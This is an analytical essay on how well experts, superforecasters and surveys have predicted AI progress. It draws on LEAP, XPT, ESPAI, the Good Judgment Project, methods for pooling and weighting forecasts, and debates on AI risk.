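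The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

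In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be due more to general optimism about their own subject than to their knowledge of it.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Those methods would have been much less useful for forecasts about the Olympiad.

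Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, overestimated progress on a question similar to one in the tournament. The user elifland (2022) asked in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* how well an AI system would do on the harder QuALITY questions by the start of 2025. The community forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. Only 36 people took part, but the case shows that even benchmark forecasts have not all been too low.

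### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP began in 2025, and several of its questions about 2026 already have answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) used some of these questions to score the past 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts.

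Two of the questions were about scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most panellists', so his errors understate theirs.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
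| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon forecasts became outdated while panellists were still making them. When that survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this figure to slightly more than double by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Todd did better on this question. He forecast 6 hours and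 considers that on track.

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he measured progress in percentage points when doublings would have been a better guide at low scores. If a system's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects another 2 points every six months will forecast 12% two years later, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will forecast 64%. Scores cannot keep doubling until they reach 100%, but doubling can turn a test that looks nearly impossible into one that looks easy within two years. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

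Another group of forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was also close. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

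The timing of the news explains part of that success. FrontierMath scores stood at 2% until OpenAI reported 24% for its o3 model in late 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that people who answered before that announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the score o3 had already reached. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The survey was accurate a year ahead once respondents knew about o3, but few of them had anticipated o3's result.

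Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Most panellists also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, not far from the actual 5.7%. These successes are less impressive than a correct forecast of a sudden change, since someone who always predicts that next year's economy will look like this year's is usually right.

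Todd is not a neutral reviewer, because he had argued in his March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also chose which questions to discuss and graded that article's informal projections himself. Even his admission that he underestimated the pace of progress supports his larger case that AI is moving fast. He does report one forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

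He also published in October, before most of the 2026 questions had closed. By then, a December forecast that the score has already passed is certain to be too low, but one that is too high may still look achievable, so a review will tend to find more forecasts that were too low than too high. This can make the errors look more one-sided than they are, but it cannot explain the size of the largest ones. The FrontierMath score was already 94% three months before a deadline for which Todd had predicted 32%.

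### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest known errors about mathematics. In 2016 the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2022 the date had moved to 2037, as Alexander's tables show. In the 2024 round, the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. A date thirty years away fits Alexander's account of how people decide how far off a hard-sounding task is.

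LEAP's 2025 question was slightly easier because AI could either solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance of 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Todd gave this a 7% chance by December 2027.

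In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem about whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

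AI took less than two years to do what the median ESPAI respondent had expected to take thirty. The median LEAP expert's forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. All three scores depend on the same event, so they are not three separate failures.

Some panellists did much better than the median. At least a quarter of LEAP's experts had given AI a 50% chance or higher by 2030, which gave them a score of 0.25 or lower. Their forecasts were in the survey results, but the median doesn't show them.

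Forecasters on Metaculus answered a stricter question. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI system to operate independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of a solution that met these conditions before 2030. Publication could come years after the mathematics is finished, so the crowd's error is probably smaller than a comparison with September 2026 suggests.

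In mathematics, at least, AI systems' skill on benchmarks carried over to research. Todd says he had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Critics of benchmarks often warn that high scores exaggerate what a system can do in practice, and forecasters who took that warning seriously would have given too little weight to the FrontierMath results.

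Mathematics also tests an older argument about which kinds of progress people can predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. They thought people could predict fairly well how long grind takes but had little hope of predicting insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

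They were right in the sense that nobody in 2012 could have given good reasons to expect a proof in 2026. But the distinction now looks less clear. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that its results covered about 9% of them. If a company can produce new ideas by running a model on thousands of problems, the number of discoveries it makes in a year may be fairly predictable, even if nobody can say which problems it will solve. A forecaster would still have had to foresee such a model.

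### Company leaders and confident sceptics

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done "pretty well". He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario, but the leading company's revenue has grown faster. The scenario put that company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

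AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much less flattering picture. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of the 11 prominent predictions it tracks and marked four of them as missed:

- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
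- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton).

The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The two assessments are compatible. The ledger counts a prediction as missed whether it was wrong by three months or ten years, while Todd asks how long the promised result took to arrive. If a leader's predicted dates were always six months too early, the ledger would count every prediction as missed, but the predictions would still give a useful idea of what was coming. This argument defends Amodei and Altman better than Hinton, since hospitals still employ radiologists five years after the date he predicted. The five predictions were also chosen for their prominence and are too few to show how reliable company leaders are in general.

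Some confident sceptics have done worse than the leaders. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting in July 2025 the progress that AI later made in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may have been lucky, since when many people make bold predictions, someone is likely to be right. But Marcus's dismissal left almost no room for what happened about a year later. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad counts heavily against their accuracy for the same reason.

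Sceptics about AI's economic impact have a better record so far. People who expected AI to become much more capable while GDP and employment stayed close to normal have been right about both. Forecasters can easily miss this combination if they feel that predicting high test scores obliges them to predict mass unemployment too.

### Unreliable, or wrong in a predictable direction?

This record offers plenty of support for critics of AGI surveys. Many ESPAI respondents in 2022 did not know what AI could already do, and respondents two years later were wrong by decades about mathematics. If researchers misjudge events less than two years away in a neighbouring field, there is little reason to trust their dates for AGI.

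Defenders reply that a biased forecast can still be useful if the bias is consistent and known. Most of the recent errors about AI's abilities were predictions that progress would come later than it did, so people could correct for them by moving the forecasts earlier. Defenders can add that ignoring the forecasters would not have helped anyone who instead firmly believed that little would happen.

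It is hard to know how large the correction should be. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. That was about 24 years away. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties in 2030, and they came close in about a quarter of that time. Dividing 24 years by four would give an AGI date of 2032. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in about a sixteenth of the time that ESPAI respondents expected, and the same correction would move AGI to late 2027. Forecasts about GDP and employment needed hardly any correction, which would leave the date at 2050. The right correction depends on whether AGI is more like a mathematics benchmark or more like a change in the economy, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of past forecasts.

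The bias has also changed over time. The results of ESPAI's 2016 milestones gave no reason to correct the 2022 answers, which then turned out to predict much slower progress than occurred. Correcting those answers based on the failed predictions of the twentieth century would have moved them later and made them worse. A correction based on the years since 2022 could also make forecasts worse if progress slows.

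Forecasters seem to learn when results arrive quickly. The 2025 survey's forecasts for FrontierMath improved as soon as people heard about o3, and Todd adjusted his methods within months. Armstrong and Sotala said predictions of human-level AI lacked this feedback. Forecasters get it for benchmarks, where a new score appears every few weeks, but not yet for AGI.

In 2030, one XPT question will provide a little evidence about forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor, if he does, and almost perfect if he doesn't.

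## Do forecasting skill and pooling help on a question this distant?

Most published forecasts of AGI weight every respondent equally, whatever their forecasting record. Choosing better forecasters, or combining their answers more cleverly, might produce a more accurate date. Both approaches have worked on questions about world politics, but nearly all of those questions had answers within about a year.

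### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

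The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the organisers put the most accurate 2%, 60 people they called superforecasters, in teams of their own.

These are the second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so scores run from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

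| Group | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork helped, but the superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.4 for people working alone. The organisers put every superforecaster in an elite team, so the table can't show how well they would have done alone.

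Superforecasters' success was not mainly luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year.

For its official entries, the project combined the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people who had good records and those who updated often. It then "extremised" the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, because if several people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. According to AI Impacts' accompanying blog post, these entries beat the tournament's control group, a plain average of ordinary forecasters' predictions, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined entries,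 so much of the gain probably came from finding good forecasters. One expert told AI Impacts that the success of extremising may have been a fluke.

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the project's data to work out why some groups did better. Their introductory example is a forecaster estimating the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in two tosses. The right answer is 25%. Someone who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who has seen the first toss has information, and can say 0% or 50%. Someone who reacts the same way to an unrelated toss is adding noise.

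Noise was the largest source of error in forecasts made thirty days before the outcome. Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating it would have cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about half, while eliminating bias would have cut them by about a quarter. The training, which the organisers designed to reduce bias, worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters had less noise, less bias and more information than untrained individuals, and the difference in noise mattered most.

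Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, dispute the conclusions about teams and training. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilled because they picked easy questions. Mellers and colleagues had tried to allow for this by comparing forecasters within each question, and the benefits of teams and training remained after they accounted for when and how often people forecast. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, has since proposed working with the critics to settle the dispute.

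### From months to decades

Questions in the tournament's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Skill still made a large difference on the longer questions. Superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at putting more than 50% on the outcome that occurred. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

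Luke Muehlhauser reports that result in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and thinks it is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining slowly beyond a year. But LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which is more than twenty times as far away as 375 days.

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in old forecasts of ten years or more and found very little that anyone could score. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which did not specify whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 was precise, but the available population figures did not settle it. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and few studies included a simple method for comparison. Organisers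 often had no plan to check the answers, so participants had little reason to try hard. Because of these gaps, the lack of proven long-range skill is only weak evidence that nobody has it.

The best direct test comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists and well-educated generalists in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Those in the 1997 round also forecast whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022.

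The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the generalists. Even for forecasts 25 years ahead, their score was about 0.05, while someone who always answered 0% would have scored about 0.12. Their warnings were also more reliable. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

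Specialists scored 0.097 on borders and generalists scored 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, calls the specialists' success on nuclear weapons surprising because earlier work found that specialists in world politics struggle to beat informed generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ because much better-defined scientific principles govern building a bomb than govern border changes. If so, the result partly supports critics of AGI surveys, who complain that intelligence has no such principles. But judgement was still of some use in forecasting borders, despite the lack of a settled science. Specialists and generalists both beat the average rate of change, even though that rate was calculated from the outcomes and no forecaster could have known it in advance.

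The study is small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. They answered at about one country a minute, and 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and acknowledge that this amounts to "loading the methodological dice". AI has not been changing slowly. AGI would also be a new kind of event, whereas the participants already knew that countries could build nuclear weapons and that borders could move.

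Many participants also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a constant 10% chance in every five years, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for the later periods than this calculation implies. The chance of AGI is unlikely to stay constant, but people who think mainly about the next few years may make the same mistake when they answer a survey about the next fifty.

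A good record may also depend on an unprecedented event not having happened yet. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the generalists gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if war had broken out in that time, the generalists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). Similarly, each year without AGI improves the record of those who thought it unlikely, and its arrival would reverse the ranking at once.

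### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Forecasting AGI seems to need both knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting, and few people have shown both. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about AI, and those in the XPT made forecasts about the growth of the computing power used to train AI systems that soon turned out to be wrong.

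Knowledge helps in forecasting. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) identifies political knowledge as one of the main predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Professional standing is a poorer guide. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters and grouped them roughly by how well they work. Past accuracy came first, and measures of expertise, such as publications and self-rated knowledge, came last.

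One option is to ask people who have both forecasting skill and knowledge of AI. Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who have studied AI closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030 when they considered it in 2023. In 2022, the XPT's superforecasters used the same definition and gave it a 25% chance by 2048. Knowledge of AI may explain part of this gap of nearly twenty years, but we can't tell how much, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and people who already think AI is important are more likely to study it.

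Discussion did not bring specialists and superforecasters to agreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion in the XPT.

Choosing between experts and superforecasters now makes little difference to the forecast date of AGI. In spring 2026, the median years from LEAP's two groups were three years apart. This agreement could mean that both groups have learned the same facts or that they are making the same mistake.

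### What averaging can remove

Averaging many forecasts works best when people's mistakes are independent, because some will be too early, others too late, and the errors will partly cancel. Suppose that *n* people each give a date for AGI, and that each person's error has a standard deviation of *s* years. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is:

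[*n* *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r* *s*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The part with *n* underneath shrinks as more people join. The rest, *s*²*r*, stays however many people answer. If *s* is 20 years, the average has these typical errors (standard deviations):

| People | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
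| 20 | 4.5 years | 11.6 years |
| 300 | 1.2 years | 11.0 years |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, asking 300 people is about as good as asking 3.3 independent ones, and adding thousands more would barely help. AI forecasters' errors are almost certainly correlated to some degree, because they rely on much of the same news.

The formula leaves out any bias that everyone shares, which averaging doesn't reduce. If everyone's forecasts tend to be 15 years too late, their average will be too. Combined with the 11 years of remaining error, this gives a typical error of √(15² + 11²), or about 19 years, nearly as large as one unbiased person's. The recent tendency to underestimate AI's abilities may be a bias of this kind.

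A survey cannot show how correlated its respondents' errors are, because an error that everyone makes does not cause disagreement. The spread of their dates depends on *s*²(1 − *r*), where *s* is the typical size of one respondent's error and *r* is the correlation between errors. A spread of 17 years could come from independent errors of 17 years, in which case the average of 300 answers would be off by about one year, or from errors of 20 years with a correlation of 0.3, in which case the average would be off by about 11 years.

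In the political tournaments, researchers could estimate bias and noise by comparing many forecasts with many outcomes. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues consider separating bias from noise "difficult, arguably impossible". The same problem limits the use of more sophisticated ways of pooling forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. They studied questions with known answers, whereas the arrival date of AGI is not yet known.

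There is some evidence that averaging still helps with long-range forecasts. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, it brought the largest gains at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a complex statistical method. They suggest that forecasters have specialised knowledge about the next five or ten years, which a complex method can exploit, but that disagreement about the next 25 is mostly noise. An average of AGI dates is therefore probably better than one randomly chosen respondent's answer, though it may still be wrong by decades.

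### A few people with a theory

If forecasters share a large error, one person who understands the subject could beat their average. Some people would therefore rather have a single forecast from someone with an explicit model of how AGI would work than the average forecast of every good forecaster. They argue that experience of leaders and governments helps people forecast politics, but that hardly anyone has comparable experience of building minds. A rule such as "projects take longer than their supporters expect" is useful, but forecasters can't use it to identify which parts of AGI are missing. Someone who can list the parts and explain how they fit together can at least estimate the remaining work.

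The nuclear forecasts give this argument some support. Tetlock and colleagues quote a participant who reasoned in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think one might reproduce the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence.

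But the nuclear specialists seem to have shared this reasoning, so it mattered little which of them you asked. People with detailed models of AGI, such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, contradict each other, so relying on one of them means assuming that person's theory is right. A detailed model may also make forecasters more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

Averaging forecasters' dates would mix incompatible theories, as Yarrow Bouchard objects. It would still be safer than picking one date at random, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The advantage is modest, since an average of bad dates can also be bad.

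Asking a few people with different models would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. In the table above, five people with correlated errors do nearly as well as 300. If the five reason differently enough to lower the correlation between their errors to 0.1, their average has a typical error of 10.6 years, slightly less than the 11 years for 300 people who think more alike. Organisers who want a more accurate date would then gain more from finding people with different, well-developed theories than from sending thousands more questionnaires.

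### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a method he calls the classical model for deciding how much weight to give each expert. Experts answer the main question and a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range, estimating a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

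With 20 test questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's range, one above it, and nine between the median and each end of the range. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern by chance at least as far as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. If three true values fall below the range and three above, with the rest split evenly around the median, the score is about 0.10. With five below and five above, it is about 0.0001.

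Someone could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The result is the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum, for example because they are overconfident, get zero weight, however much they have published. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' forecasts on the question of interest.

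Questions about next year's benchmark scores or AI company revenues could test AGI forecasters, and LEAP is already producing them. Weighting forecasters by their results on these questions would be fairer than weighting them by job title. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a way to score people before any answers are known, by measuring how close each forecast is to the group's consensus. That could be a serious mistake for AGI. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, until the outcome was known, this method would have marked down the experts who were far above the median, even though they turned out to be right.

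Cooke's method treats the test questions as independent evidence, so someone who failed to foresee one better language model could lose marks on twenty benchmarks for the same mistake.

Using only test questions about AI's abilities would also favour people who are optimistic about all technology. A better set would include questions on topics where that optimism leads to errors, such as the cost of clean hydrogen or the effect of AI on employment.

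Even with a well-chosen set, we would have to assume that skill at short-range questions carries over to AGI. Tetlock and colleagues' data offer limited support for this, because the forecasters who did better over the first five years seemed to lose accuracy more slowly over the following twenty. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that to give good forecasters no extra weight, we would have to be certain that some abrupt change had made their past record worthless. This supports giving them somewhat more weight, but not letting one or two high scorers decide the date, which could easily happen under Cooke's steep penalties.

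Weighting forecasters by their recent results would probably make the combined date earlier, because those who expected rapid progress have been more accurate over the last few years. Before relying on such weights, LEAP's organisers could check whether the panellists who did best on questions about 2026 are still ahead on questions about 2030 that they answered at the same time. If they are, the evidence of skill would cover forecasts about five years ahead instead of one, but the experts' median date for AGI would still be twenty years beyond that.

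## Do debates and argument contests improve estimates?

Averaging and weighting combine people's forecasts without changing anyone's mind. Debates, persuasion tournaments and essay contests are meant to change minds, but for different purposes. A speaker in a public debate wants to persuade the audience, and can do so with a false claim. Two researchers who disagree may only want to find the crux, a question whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one of them. They can learn exactly why they disagree without either becoming more accurate. Forecasters who exchange arguments hope to end up with a more accurate probability.

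### What a debate win measures

In June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained support won. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won with a swing of three percentage points.

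Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and the comments below it describe a debate after which most of the audience still disagreed with the winners. Support for the resolution fell from 67% to 64%, although 92% of the audience had said at the start that the debate might change their minds.

Even the small swing may not be real. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and an early count put support at 61%. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many people replied. If 1,000 randomly chosen audience members had replied, the margin of error would be about three points either way, as large as the swing.

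The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The votes can't show how many people changed their opinions, because they only measure the net change. If 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the net change would also have been three points.

Voters did not give a probability or a date, so someone who thought AI had a 1% chance of destroying humanity and someone who thought it had a 60% chance could both have voted yes. The numbers speakers mentioned were easy to misremember. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, first listed Bengio's estimate of the risk to humanity as 10% to 50%. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI, and that he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

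Some debates have no winner. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced a discussion at a leading AI conference in which four researchers, including Bengio, would compare definitions, milestones and evidence about timelines. This format is better suited than a contest to finding the point on which a disagreement depends, but nobody can tell how it affected listeners' estimates unless the listeners write down their forecasts before and after.

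### Four months of paid argument

Participants in the XPT gave probabilities, argued for months and could earn money by arguing well. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and related subjects, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. It said teams would try to persuade others to change their views "in the right direction".

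The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and participants revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

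The organisers could not directly reward accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100. Instead they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. If the others are careful, each participant has a reason to look for the evidence they will find. But the group may be wrong, which is a problem for any score based on consensus.

To reward persuasion, the organisers had participants vote for the teammates who wrote the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes.

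These were the median forecasts about AGI and a similar milestone at the end:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. Only nine AI experts gave a date for it, and only five answered the questions about Bostrom.

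The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 38% during the tournament. The AI experts' spread rose by 35%. On the Bostrom questions, the experts' spread roughly tripled, though with five people, one change of mind could have caused that. The superforecasters' growing agreement was not a sign of accuracy, since the Forecasting Research Institute later found that they had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts had.

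Months of argument also didn't make participants' own answers consistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because that period includes all the years up to 2070. If every expert had been consistent, the medians would have been too. Among superforecasters, about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may have rushed it.

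The two groups were furthest apart on the risk from AI. Experts began with a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and ended with 3%. Superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, calls persuasion "largely a wash" in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He warns that news during the tournament, rather than argument, may have lowered the experts' forecasts.

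Karger remembers unproductive exchanges in which an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, when the reasoning behind the original forecast was no longer fresh. Another wanted video calls because they had rarely seen anyone learn much in a comment thread. A reader of the results added that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

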